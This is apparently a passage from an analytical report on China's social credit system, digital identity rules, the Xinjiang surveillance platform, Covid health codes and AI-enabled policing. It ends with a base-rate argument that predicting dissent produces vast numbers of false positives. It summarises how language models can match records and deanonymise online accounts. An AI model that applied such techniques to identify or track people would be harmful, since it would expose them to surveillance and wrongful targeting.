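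The State Council has therefore forced agencies to share records with the centre, but it has not made them share with one another. This could be seen as a privacy safeguard, though one that protects agencies at least as much as companies, because a company has no say in whether its regulator consents to sharing. The company can, however, look up its own results and object to them.

The plan also addresses inconsistency among local schemes. Each industry regulator must write one national set of rules for rating companies, and local governments may not use their own rules without the regulator's approval. By the end of 2026, regulators must find and clean up local ratings that don't follow the national rules. If they carry out the order, differences like the one between Ningbo's environmental blacklist and those of other cities should become rarer.

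The plan does not grade individuals, although a small company's rating inevitably reflects on its owner. Backer expects automated systems to be critical to producing the ratings, but the plan does not mention AI.

Two catalogues set limits on the records and the consequences. A catalogue that the NDRC and other departments had issued by early April 2026 limits "public credit information" to 13 categories, including registration details and court judgments, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). The grading plan loosens this limit for companies by letting departments add other information from their work if it reflects a company's credit. By early November 2026 the NDRC and the central bank had added a national list of rewards, which does cover individuals. It names 25 kinds of trustworthy people and organisations and more than 200 benefits, some from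 airlines, banks and internet companies, according to a Yicai editorial. Yicai hopes that a single list will break down barriers between departments and regions. If it does, officials will find it easier to join records for rewards than they did for penalties, because few people object to being listed for benefits such as faster passage through airports.

### The digital identity rules of November 2026

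On 27 November 2026, China's internet regulator and ten other bodies, including the police ministry, the central bank and the tax administration, published the *Provisions on the Interoperability and Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identity*. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027 and are meant to let one identity work across regions, industries and online platforms. They matter for social credit because they would give private services and government offices a common way to recognise the same person.

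A person applies for a digital identity, and the police check who they are. The person then receives a permanent identifier and a private cryptographic key. A university, for instance, can issue a digital degree certificate tied to that identifier. When an employer asks for proof, the graduate can show the whole certificate or only that they have a degree, and the employer checks it on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Companies, government offices and industrial equipment can also have such identities, and the regulators encourage their use for AI agents.

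The government wants to connect the new identity with existing ones in finance, tax, transport and customs. The regulator plans trials in these four fields, according to its published answers to journalists' questions.

Under the rules, registration is voluntary, and users can stop using their identity. A company that provides identity services may link someone's identifier to their other accounts only if its business requires this and the user agrees, and it may not use records of identity checks for profiling or marketing. But these limits on linking and using data apply only to service providers. The police and the other authorities that verify identities have only a general duty to protect personal data, and must keep complete records of the verification process.

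The Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026), a rights group, argues that the system could help officials piece together a person's spending, travel and online activity. It points out that an operator authorised by the internet regulator will run the blockchain, that every participating institution must use the state's service, and that the rules provide for no independent oversight. The danger is plausible, but the system has not started yet. The police can already search for people by identity number, so a common identifier would help them most with records from private platforms, especially if apps began to require it in practice while it remained officially voluntary.

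The rules do not require any agency to share its records. A shared identity makes records easier to match once someone has them, but a tax office that did not want to share in October 2026 can still refuse in April 2027.

### What AI agents can do with old systems

Governments put off replacing old software for decades because it was slow and expensive. In 2026 the cost fell sharply. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, from July 2026, describes how the AI model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of a programming tool called Bun into the Rust language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November 2026. One engineer did most of the work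 with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

At that price, the AI needed to rebuild a thousand government systems of similar size would cost 120 million dollars, which any large state could pay. Engineers' wages, new hardware and data transfer would add to the cost. Government systems may also be harder to rebuild than either example. Programmers can check a translated program by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, but they can't use such a test to find out what a clerk meant by "type 3" in a column from 2011, or to fill in a fine that nobody entered.

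An agent could often use the agencies' existing files and software without rewriting anything. It could read the images and spreadsheets that model cities uploaded, work out which column holds the amount of a fine, and convert everything to one format. It could also operate an old program through its normal screens, as a clerk does, and copy the records out. This would remove much of the need for the common standards that Chinese officials are still writing.

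Matching is harder when a record has no identity number, as with a handwritten complaint or a neighbour's report. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the classic method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It compares two records detail by detail. Each detail that agrees multiplies the odds that both records belong to the same person by *m*/*u*, where *m* is the chance of agreement if the records belong to the same person and *u* is the chance of agreement if they belong to different people.

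Suppose a complaint gives a common name and a birth date, and twelve people in China fit both. The odds that any one of them wrote it are 1 to 11. The complaint also mentions a workplace. If the writer's file would show that workplace 90 per cent of the time, and a stranger's file 0.2 per cent of the time, a match multiplies the odds by 450, to about 41 to 1. Those odds are good enough for a police officer deciding whom to visit first, but an agency that made ten million matches at the same odds would put about 240,000 records in the wrong person's file.

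Language models can find such details in ordinary text and recognise when two different descriptions mean the same thing. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer found that the best models, given few or no examples, matched records about as well as older models trained on thousands of examples. Their tests used product listings and academic publications, which are tidier than a village committee's notes, and where a wrong match puts no one at risk.

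In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues built a system to link a person's accounts on different sites. It picked out identifying clues from a user's posts, such as a job or a home town, and searched for similar profiles elsewhere. A language model then compared the best candidates and rejected weak matches. In one test, the system linked accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Across all the tests, it found up to 68 per cent of the true matches while 90 per cent of the links it reported were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. For a thousand people, that best result would mean about 680 correct identifications and 76 false ones.

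The researchers knew the right answers in that test because the forum users had mentioned their other profiles themselves. A careful dissident gives away much less. The technique would also add little on Chinese platforms, which must already check their users' real identities, so the police can ask them for a name. It matters more for Chinese citizens who write anonymously on foreign sites, whose owners are much less likely to hand over names.

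### What still takes an order from the top

Capable AI might let a ruler skip the slow work of setting standards, negotiating formats and building shared databases. An agent with access to every ministry's files could assemble one person's record on request, without changing the files or keeping a permanent central database.

The weak point is the phrase "with access to every ministry's files". Someone has to grant that access, and the agencies that ignored memoranda for years have the same reasons to stall when the request comes from an AI project. In 2019, Alibaba and Tencent were technically able to send loan data to Baihang but did not want to. These cases fit Brussee's view that building the architecture is easier than getting departments to agree on it, and the fit improves as the architecture gets cheaper.

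| Obstacle | What capable AI could do | What would need an order |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, images and clashing formats | Read and convert them | Access to the files |
| Old software | Rewrite it or operate it | Approval to switch over |
| Missing or wrong identity numbers | Match people from other details | A rule on how many errors to accept |
| Records that agencies never send | Find signs of gaps | Punishment for officials who withhold data |
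| Different meanings of "credit" | Read local rules and explain each entry | One definition for everyone |
| An agency's right to refuse onward sharing | Nothing | Repeal of the consent rule |

Ordering agencies to share data has worked poorly on its own. Chinese leaders have repeatedly told agencies to share credit data, most recently in the guideline of March 2025 and the grading plan a year later, which suggests that the earlier orders fell short. An agency can comply by uploading a large amount of worthless data, as the model cities did.

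AI could make the next order easier to enforce. In Yuxi, inspectors looked at 40 records in a month when the city collected more than 10,000. Software could compare every upload with court judgments, company announcements, news reports and bank payments. If a factory announced that it had paid an environmental fine that the bureau had never reported, the program could flag the bureau. Officials who now rely on nobody noticing would have to send the record or explain why they hadn't. This seems to me the most important change, because a bureaucratic obstacle would become partly an engineering problem.

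Agencies could respond by using their own AI to produce plausible records, much as Meritown's officials invented theirs by hand. But an invented fine also needs a matching payment and someone at a company who remembers paying it.

A leader might still prefer to keep some agencies' records separate, because whoever ran a complete database on every citizen would also hold files on ministers, generals and the leader's family, and could use them. The law also still limits how far officials can automate decisions. MERICS reads a 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties as requiring a human to evaluate evidence that officials collected digitally. The leadership could repeal that rule as easily as the consent rule.

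The next few years should show whether old software or unwilling agencies were the main obstacle to sharing records. If it was software, the share of industry blacklist records reaching the national platform should rise far above 10 to 25 per cent wherever local governments adopt AI agents, with or without new orders. If it was unwilling agencies, the share should rise mainly for the company data that the 2026 plan makes compulsory, and stay low for the rest.

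## Police platforms, health codes and AI cameras

Outside the social credit system, Chinese authorities have combined records far more sensitive than fines and permits. Years before MERICS found model cities uploading spreadsheets of penalties, police in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, were matching the phone, travel and electricity records of everyone who lived there. In 2020, cities across the country took only weeks to start assigning residents one of three colours that determined where they could go. Police are now adding language models to their cameras.

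### What went into the Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data about people and flags some of them for officials to investigate. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, said in March 2016 that it had won a contract for a program to predict terrorism from everyday behaviour. By June 2017, the platform was flagging thousands of people a week.

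Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used with the platform, and a Berlin security firm reverse-engineered it. Nobody could log in, so the analysis shows the app's instructions to officials but not how the central computers worked.

The platform received data from street cameras, some of which could recognise faces. It also received data from police checkpoints, the gates of housing estates and schools, and "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It drew on household electricity use and parcel deliveries as well. Petrol stations had made drivers swipe their identity cards since July 2016. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly read the identifying numbers of the phones people carried through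 them.

Officials typed in much of the rest during home visits, including people's height, blood type, car colour, bank account, religious practice and relatives abroad. Everything was stored under the person's national identity number. In Tekes County in early 2018, a village party secretary picked a household and a car at random, and a technician immediately brought up their locations and details of the family. The secretary was showing off to a superior, so the demonstration may have made the system look better than it was. Still, the system comes closer to linking people's records than anything in social credit does.

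The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included unofficial imams, people who had stopped using a smartphone, people who rarely used their front door, and people who had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship.

Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules of the form "if a, then b". If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, it sent an official to find out why. A leaked police bulletin from June 2017, the Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), contains another such rule. That rule counted at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times in under two years. An ordinary database could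 apply both rules. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods.

Under one group of rules, the platform marked a phone, identity card or car as "off-grid" when it dropped out of the records, and an official had to explain the gap. Leaving a phone switched off, the most obvious way to escape surveillance, could therefore make its owner a suspect.

### From a flag to a camp

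The app sent each flag to officials as an "investigative mission". If a household had used too much electricity, the official asked why and picked an answer from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or "no explanation". Depending on the mission, officials also had to search the person's phone and record their relatives and bank details. The official then marked whether the person seemed suspicious and needed a police investigation. Since 2014, Xinjiang had sent out 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and watch residents, and many of them used the app.

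The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), from the same leak, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four areas of southern Xinjiang in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
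| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |

That leaves about 2 per cent, so officials cleared almost nobody. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published them. But the documents fit well with the app's code and other leaked lists.

Another leaked bulletin, Xinjiang Party Committee's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), helps explain why so few people went free. It told officials to put people in "concentrated training" while investigating further if they could not rule out a suspicion. A weak rule for flagging people could therefore do great harm, because those flagged had to prove their innocence.

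Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms. T's sister. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism in about one in ten detentions, but did not accuse even these detainees of committing, inciting or plotting violence. Courts and prosecutors seem to have had no part in the detentions.

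Officials and police also shaped these decisions. An official told Human Rights Watch that the authorities set arrest quotas, and that police filled them with drunkards, "people who are lazy" and people who argued with their neighbours. Later the same official and others grew tired and began to fake their checks. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask, "you were working the fields?", and record that all was well. So the same kind of flag could send someone to a camp in one year and lead officials to record a false all-clear in another.

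The data also had gaps and errors. Bulletin No. 14 reported problems with people who had moved away, phones registered in other names, and dead people whose papers were still in use. In the app, officials could explain a missing car by noting that it had left Xinjiang. There was a similar option for missing people, which Human Rights Watch took as a hint that the platform was not connected to its counterparts elsewhere, since those would have spotted them.

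The platform also restricted people who were not in camps. Alim (not his real name) moved around freely for a week after his release from a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him that they updated the list every day, and advised him to stay at home. Blacklisted debtors can pay what they owe or appeal, but Alim had neither option.

By 2018 and 2019, officials were using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" Uyghurs for factory work in other provinces. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the same contractor built a system with the same name in Yinchuan, a city with a large Muslim population outside Xinjiang, for 281 million yuan (about US$43 million). It is unclear how the police there use it.

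### Three colours for a pandemic

The health codes of 2020 to 2022 covered far more people but assessed only how likely someone was to be carrying Covid-19. On 6 February 2020, Hangzhou asked Alibaba for a phone program that would let employees return to work. It went live within four days, according to Cong in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*. Tencent launched a health code in Shenzhen at about the same time. *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports that the codes soon reached more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users.

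Users entered their name, identity number, symptoms and recent travel. The program added test results, hospital and transport records, and their phone's location history. It then gave each user a green, yellow or red code, using an exact formula that was kept secret. People with a green code could move freely, while a yellow code meant one week of quarantine and a red code meant two. To return to green, people in quarantine had to report normal health every day for the whole period.

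Guards at the entrances to shops, offices and housing estates checked the colour on each visitor's phone. In many places visitors first had to scan a code on the wall, which recorded their visit. The app also sent data to the police, according to a New York Times analysis cited in *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19*.

All this took a lot of manual work. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) draws on 38 interviews with people who had used the codes. One community worker, Caixia, had to put up iron fences around an old housing estate because it had too many entrances for guards to watch. Residents broke the fences or jumped over them.

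### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022, four small banks in Henan, a province in central China, stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Over the following months, hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand answers from regulators. Many found that their health codes had turned red. Two depositors who had come with their families told the news site Sixth Tone that only their own codes had changed, which is hard to explain by infection risk.

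Depositors complained online and to reporters, and the city's party discipline body opened an investigation. It found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Only 446 were in Zhengzhou, where their codes turned red when they scanned in at certain sites. The other 871 were elsewhere, so officials were also trying to stop people from setting out for the city.

Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, two senior members of the city's Covid command, had made the decision, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Feng was deputy head of the party committee that oversees the city's police and courts, and Zhang ran the local branch of the Communist Youth League. Three other people carried out their instructions. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reported that the authorities punished all five and announced the punishments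 only five days after the investigation began. But Sixth Tone found that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones the following month.

This is the best-documented case of Chinese officials using a mass digital system to stop a protest, and it needed no prediction or AI. Officials had to know who the depositors were and be able to change the colour of their health codes. Guards at the doors then enforced the codes, probably without knowing that they were helping to break up a protest.

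The rules offered little protection. *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19* reports that official notices had barred any other use of personal data collected for Covid control. Publicity stopped the officials for a time. The depositors were sympathetic victims of a bank scandal, and they could still reach reporters. A few dissidents with red codes might have found it much harder to prove that the colour was false.

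### What held the health codes together

Agencies that had ignored memoranda about credit data for years supported the health codes within weeks. The codes had a single, clear goal. The government had also made every public body, company, neighbourhood and household responsible for controlling the virus, so refusing to help was riskier than sharing data. People needed a green code to buy food or go to work, which made scanning compulsory in practice. By scanning, they kept the records up to date themselves, a job that nobody wants to do for social credit.

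The health codes also needed less integration than it seemed. Most cities kept their own systems, and 21 of the 38 people in Liu's study had travelled between cities and used more than one. TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) explains that the national platform was designed as a directory linking local databases. A guard needed to see only a colour, so agencies could share a result without sharing the records behind it. They could share a political rating in the same way.

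The coloured codes stopped working when China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. Zheng Lei, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Yicai Global that officials should destroy, seal or fully anonymise the test results and venue records, and return the other data to the agencies that had supplied it. This would in effect restore the old data silos. Even if officials followed his advice, a government that needed only days to start the first health code could quickly build another.

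### Cameras that police can search by typing

China's older camera network could find someone only if the police already had a picture of them. Newer software lets an officer type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage, according to *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times investigation by Olcott (2026). Such models usually turn both pictures and phrases into long lists of numbers, and are trained so that a picture and its description get similar numbers. The search then returns the frames whose numbers are closest to those of the phrase.

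This matters for watching people who are not under suspicion, because officers can search for a kind of person or event, such as everyone who carried a banner on a certain street, without a name or photograph. They still cannot learn from silent footage what two people said to each other.

The evidence that police use these tools is weaker than the headline suggests. Industry executives said police in Hangzhou, where the camera maker Hikvision is based, already had the new tools and were saving a lot of time, but the executives have an interest in saying so. The description of the search function comes from Hikvision's own products and one of its executives. Vendors also say their systems can warn of crowds forming or of someone lingering by a bridge who may be suicidal, but nobody has published how often these warnings are right.

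Tenders show what local governments want to buy. The town of Yaodu in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect "abnormal behaviour", or about 5,100 yuan (750 dollars) per camera. Police in Datong asked for cameras that recognise a person's gender, posture and clothing. The 12 tenders that Olcott reviewed ranged from just under one million to about ten million yuan per district. If China's roughly 2,800 county-level districts each spent ten million yuan, the total would be 28 billion, less than a tenth of the 300 billion that analysts think the first generation of equipment cost.

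Money is an obstacle to the upgrade. The new cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and some local governments have not paid their existing bills. Hikvision gave up five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, and a person with direct knowledge blamed payment problems. To save money, some police forces are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the local servers that process the video. If that works well, the upgrade could spread much faster than new cameras do.

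### AI in police stations, courts and prisons

In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) traced the use of AI through the rest of the criminal justice system. They relied largely on state media, tenders and police announcements, and warn that officials and vendors have reason to exaggerate.

A clear case of effective surveillance came in late 2022, during China's "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns. Police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. They used face recognition, phone tracking and biometric databases, not language models.

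Shanghai's Pudong district has a "City Brain" that combines data on everything from rubbish to emergency calls. It launched in 2018 and had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In a 2023 tender, one town in the district sought software to monitor crowds in real time and trigger alarms, which could be passed up to the City Brain. The tender did not specify which crowds should set off an alarm, and it does not prove that the software works.

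Many police forces announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that anyone can download and run. Police in Weiyuan County, in the poor western province of Gansu, said their version could analyse suspects' movements. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that most police uses were still pilots and that officers mainly used the model for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Their only source for the point about drafting is a 2024 book, which predates these announcements. Their judgement is plausible for October 2025 but may already be out of date.

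Courts and prosecutors have gone further. Shanghai's "206 System", launched in 2019 by the speech recognition company iFlyTek, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks evidence, advises on whether to arrest a suspect and estimates how dangerous they are. Shanghai's prosecutors also have a newer AI model that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. If a prosecutor wants probation and the model recommends prison, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. A human formally decides, but these requirements make the software's advice harder to reject. Defence lawyers cannot examine the data or the algorithm behind the 206 System.

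In Shenzhen, an AI system drafts judgments for judges to confirm, so far only in civil and commercial cases. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in August 2023. One in Guangzhou used face recognition at roll call to flag prisoners who looked angry, and a psychologist then intervened. A vendor called Tipsoft advertises scores for how dangerous and how "vicious" a prisoner is, but there is no evidence that the scores measure either.

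### How they compare with social credit

| System | Coverage | Speed | Legal restraint | Political purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | About 8.5 million people | Slow to list, instant at the ticket office | Written grounds, notice and a way off | Mainly debt collection |
| Xinjiang platform | Everyone in one region | Daily updates | Almost none | Control of a minority |
| Health codes | At least 900 million users | A colour could change at a doorway | Weak, apart from publicity | Disease control, but protest control in Henan |
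| AI cameras | Mostly dense urban areas so far | Real-time alerts, according to vendors | Little outside the party | Crime, safety and unrest |

The comparison supports Brussee's view that Chinese digital projects move quickly when leaders see a threat to the regime. Xinjiang's police and the Covid commands had strong backing from top leaders, and local officials who held back took a serious risk. The NDRC has never had that kind of power over other ministries. Better technology does not explain the difference, since the Xinjiang platform's known rules were simple and the health codes relied on guards and fences.

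Neither system shows that China could run such a system nationwide and permanently. The Xinjiang platform covered one region and exhausted the officials who ran it. The health codes covered most of the country, but for less than three years, and were used to assess people on only one question.

Capable AI would ease some of these limits. It could read the contents of a seized phone and detect officials' faked checks or invented records like Meritown's. It could also flag people under vaguer rules than "if a, then b". In southern Xinjiang, officials caused the harm by treating any remaining doubt as a reason for detention, and a more capable program working under the same orders could have filled the camps faster.

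### Is social credit connected to any of this?

There is no documented flow of data from social credit blacklists or points schemes into the Xinjiang platform or the health codes. The platform's list of 36 types of people does not mention debts, court judgments or a credit score. The Aksu List describes some detainees as "untrustworthy", but the Chinese phrase means that officials do not feel at ease about them. The social credit blacklists use a different term, for people who have broken their word.

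Human Rights Watch compared the two systems' records to check that the Aksu List was genuine. It looked up nearly 200 identity numbers from the list on the court's blacklist website and found two matches, or about 1 per cent, which is close to the share of all Chinese adults on the blacklist. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that blacklisted debtors were especially likely to be held in a camp.

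The clearest link is in Shanghai. Ryan and colleagues report that two academics with inside access to the 206 System, using data from 2018 to 2021, found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including the suspect's credit history, in decisions on arrest, bail and pretrial detention. It is unclear whether "credit history" meant central bank files, the court blacklist or something else, or how much it counted. Still, a record made for lenders or creditors could help decide whether someone waits for trial at home or in a cell.

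## Predicting who will oppose the state

Blacklists and points schemes record what people have already done. Courts list debtors after they fail to pay, and Meritown deducted points after a resident went out without a mask. In the feared scenario, the state would also forecast what people will do, identifying someone who will organise a strike next spring while that person is still living an ordinary life.

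A lender can base its forecasts on many past loans with known outcomes, but the police know only about the dissidents they have caught.

Some of what companies sell as prediction is detection. A program that flags a message inviting friends to a march has found someone who is already organising, which is much easier than identifying who will send such a message a year from now.

### What the Geedge files show

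Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of its internal files appeared online, including source code, test reports and briefings. The files link the company to a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*.

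In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University in the US, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found evidence of a system that combines each citizen's internet traffic, location and social contacts in one profile. Minutes and progress reports show Geedge's researchers exploring how large language models could analyse this data. They wanted to link people's movements to their online activity in real time, build profiles of people they considered "harmful", and work out what those people might do next and with whom. The online activity included the films people watched and the books they read, according to NDTV's summary of a New York Times report on the files.

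Other designs in the leak are much simpler. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes a database of "high-risk users" that marks people who often change SIM cards, make international calls or use tools to get around censorship. The system would also map the locations of a monitored group's members and raise an alarm when an unusual crowd forms. The alarm detects crowds that are already forming, although the designers hoped it would warn them of protests in advance. Geedge's products can give individual internet users a reputation score based on their online activity, according to *The Internet Coup*, a technical analysis quoted by OSnews. This score, from a censorship company, is closer to the popular idea of a citizen score than most of the social credit system is.

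Nobody outside Geedge knows how accurate the system's predictions are. Benson and Goldstein say that its capabilities are unclear and that its predictions may be weaker than its designers hope. NDTV nevertheless told readers that the company was "on the verge" of turning a film plot about predicting enemies into reality. The files are good evidence of what a well-connected Chinese company was trying to build in 2024, but they are not good evidence that it can identify future dissidents.

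Vendors' claims are even weaker evidence. TechRadar's *AI to power China's policing future* reports that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing showed language models they said could identify high-risk people. A research institute of the police ministry said its tool had collected more than 30 billion messages from 70 million accounts on Telegram, a messaging app that China blocks. That averages about 430 messages per account, which would reveal some users' politics but almost nothing about others. Sellers of predictive AI exaggerate outside China too. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* found that an American company's pitch to the US military did not always match reality.

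### When the chips ran short

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most powerful GPUs, the chips that train and run large AI models. Nvidia then sold China slower versions, including the A800, until Washington restricted those too a year later. In the 2024 files, Geedge's researchers complain of "GPU limitations".

They then turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores people, places and things along with the links between them. A graph can quickly show that two suspects share a phone number, but it can't interpret a sarcastic message. The team also tried to get more out of its existing A800s by fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples of a particular task) in two stages.

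Benson and Goldstein conclude that the export controls slowed Geedge, and argue for stricter ones. They accept that Beijing will find ways around any ban, but think a delay would give democracies time to prepare defences. The researchers' complaint is direct evidence that chips mattered. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the argument relies on the timing of events in one company's files, which end in 2024. Geedge might have used graphs anyway, since they need little computing power and are well suited to tracing contacts.

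Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission that the US government had eased the controls in late 2025. Benson and Goldstein report that the US government approved sales of Nvidia's more advanced H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers, who immediately placed large orders. The Chinese government blocked the orders, partly to help its own chip makers. Chinese leaders apparently did not consider the chip shortage an emergency.

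A rough calculation suggests why a state might cope better than Geedge did. Suppose, as a guess, that a billion adults each send and receive 2,000 tokens of text a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and that one chip running a small model can process 10,000 tokens a second. About 2,300 chips, running day and night, could process everything. A larger model that reasoned at length about each person might need a hundred times as many chips, and the state would then compete with China's AI companies for them. But a large state could probably already afford a quick first scan of everyone's messages.

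### Ten million wrong flags

Dissent is rare, which creates a problem for prediction that more chips would not remove. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a system is meant to detect. Suppose that 100,000 of a billion adults, or 1 in 10,000, will organise dissent, and that a test gives the right answer for 99 per cent of them and 99 per cent of everyone else.

The test finds 99,000 of the organisers. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999.9 million adults, or about 10 million people. These errors are called false positives. Although the test classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, only about 1 in 100 of those it flags is an organiser.

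Now suppose the police give everyone on this list a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's.

| Tests failed | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99,000 | 9,999,000 | 1% |
| Two | 98,010 | 99,990 | 49.5% |
| Three | 97,030 | 1,000 | 99% |

The arithmetic is the same as for matching records. The odds that a random adult is an organiser start at 1 to 9,999. An organiser is 99 times as likely as anyone else to fail a test, so each failed test multiplies the odds by 99. After two failed tests the odds are almost even, and after a third they are about 97 to 1. On paper, three good tests would let a police state identify organisers with very few mistakes.

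Real tests rarely make independent errors, because they draw on the same behaviour. A student writing a thesis on labour unrest reads banned websites, phones activists and visits factories during strikes. One program might examine the student's browsing and another their movements, but both would wrongly flag the student because of the thesis research. Suppose a fifth of the people whom the first test wrongly flags are like this student and would fail any test. After the second test, about 2.1 million innocent people remain on the list, and only 4.5 per cent of the flags are right, instead of the half expected if the errors were independent. A third test barely helps, because the same two million people fail it too.

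Different models can make many of the same errors. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, reports a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people, with data on taxes, jobs, housing and family ties. The best of these models wrongly predicted a child for 9 per cent of the people who did not have one. Among the roughly one million people in the final test, the top five models all wrongly predicted a child for the same 9,724 people, compared with about five if they had all shared that 9 per cent rate and erred independently. All five also missed the same 21 per cent of people who did have a child, and combining the models did not improve the results.

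### How well anyone can predict a life

The assumption of 99 per cent accuracy is generous. Having a child is easier to study than dissent because it is common, the registers record it reliably, and Dutch parents have no reason to hide it from the state. But the best register model identified only 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and only 55 per cent of its positive predictions were right. A test for dissent with the same error rates, used on the billion adults above, would produce about 90 million false positives, or some 1,400 for every organiser it identified.

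Other attempts to predict people's lives have also gone badly. In the best known, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used a survey of more than 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, such as school grades. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine. They submitted 160 models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The challenge scored them using R², which is 0 for a model that guesses the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best model for grades scored 0.19.

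Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisers had happened to choose six difficult outcomes. For *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same survey. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A model with just one input was usually almost as good as the elaborate ones. The most predictable outcomes change slowly or follow a known path, such as whether the parents were married (0.63) and the child's height (0.62).

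Interviews with 40 of the families helped explain the failures. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) describe a boy they call Charles, whose grades were predicted to average 3.15 out of 4 but averaged 1.75. That term he had moved his online schooling to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out. The data used for the prediction stopped at age nine, so they could not have shown this change.

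Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

Here X is the model's data about a person, f(X) is its prediction and Y is the actual outcome. The first term after the equals sign, irreducible error, measures how much outcomes differ among people who look identical in the data. The other term, learning error, measures how far the model's prediction is from the true average for those people. Better algorithms can reduce learning error, but reducing irreducible error requires different data, such as more facts about each person, or a different task, such as forecasting over a shorter period.

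Language models have brought some progress. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model correctly predicted the next major event in someone's life 61.6 per cent of the time, against 58.2 per cent for the best older method. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the older method. This is a real advance in predicting timing, but many of the events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as when military service ends after it has begun. In the Dutch contest, a language model fine-tuned on life histories did slightly worse than an older method.

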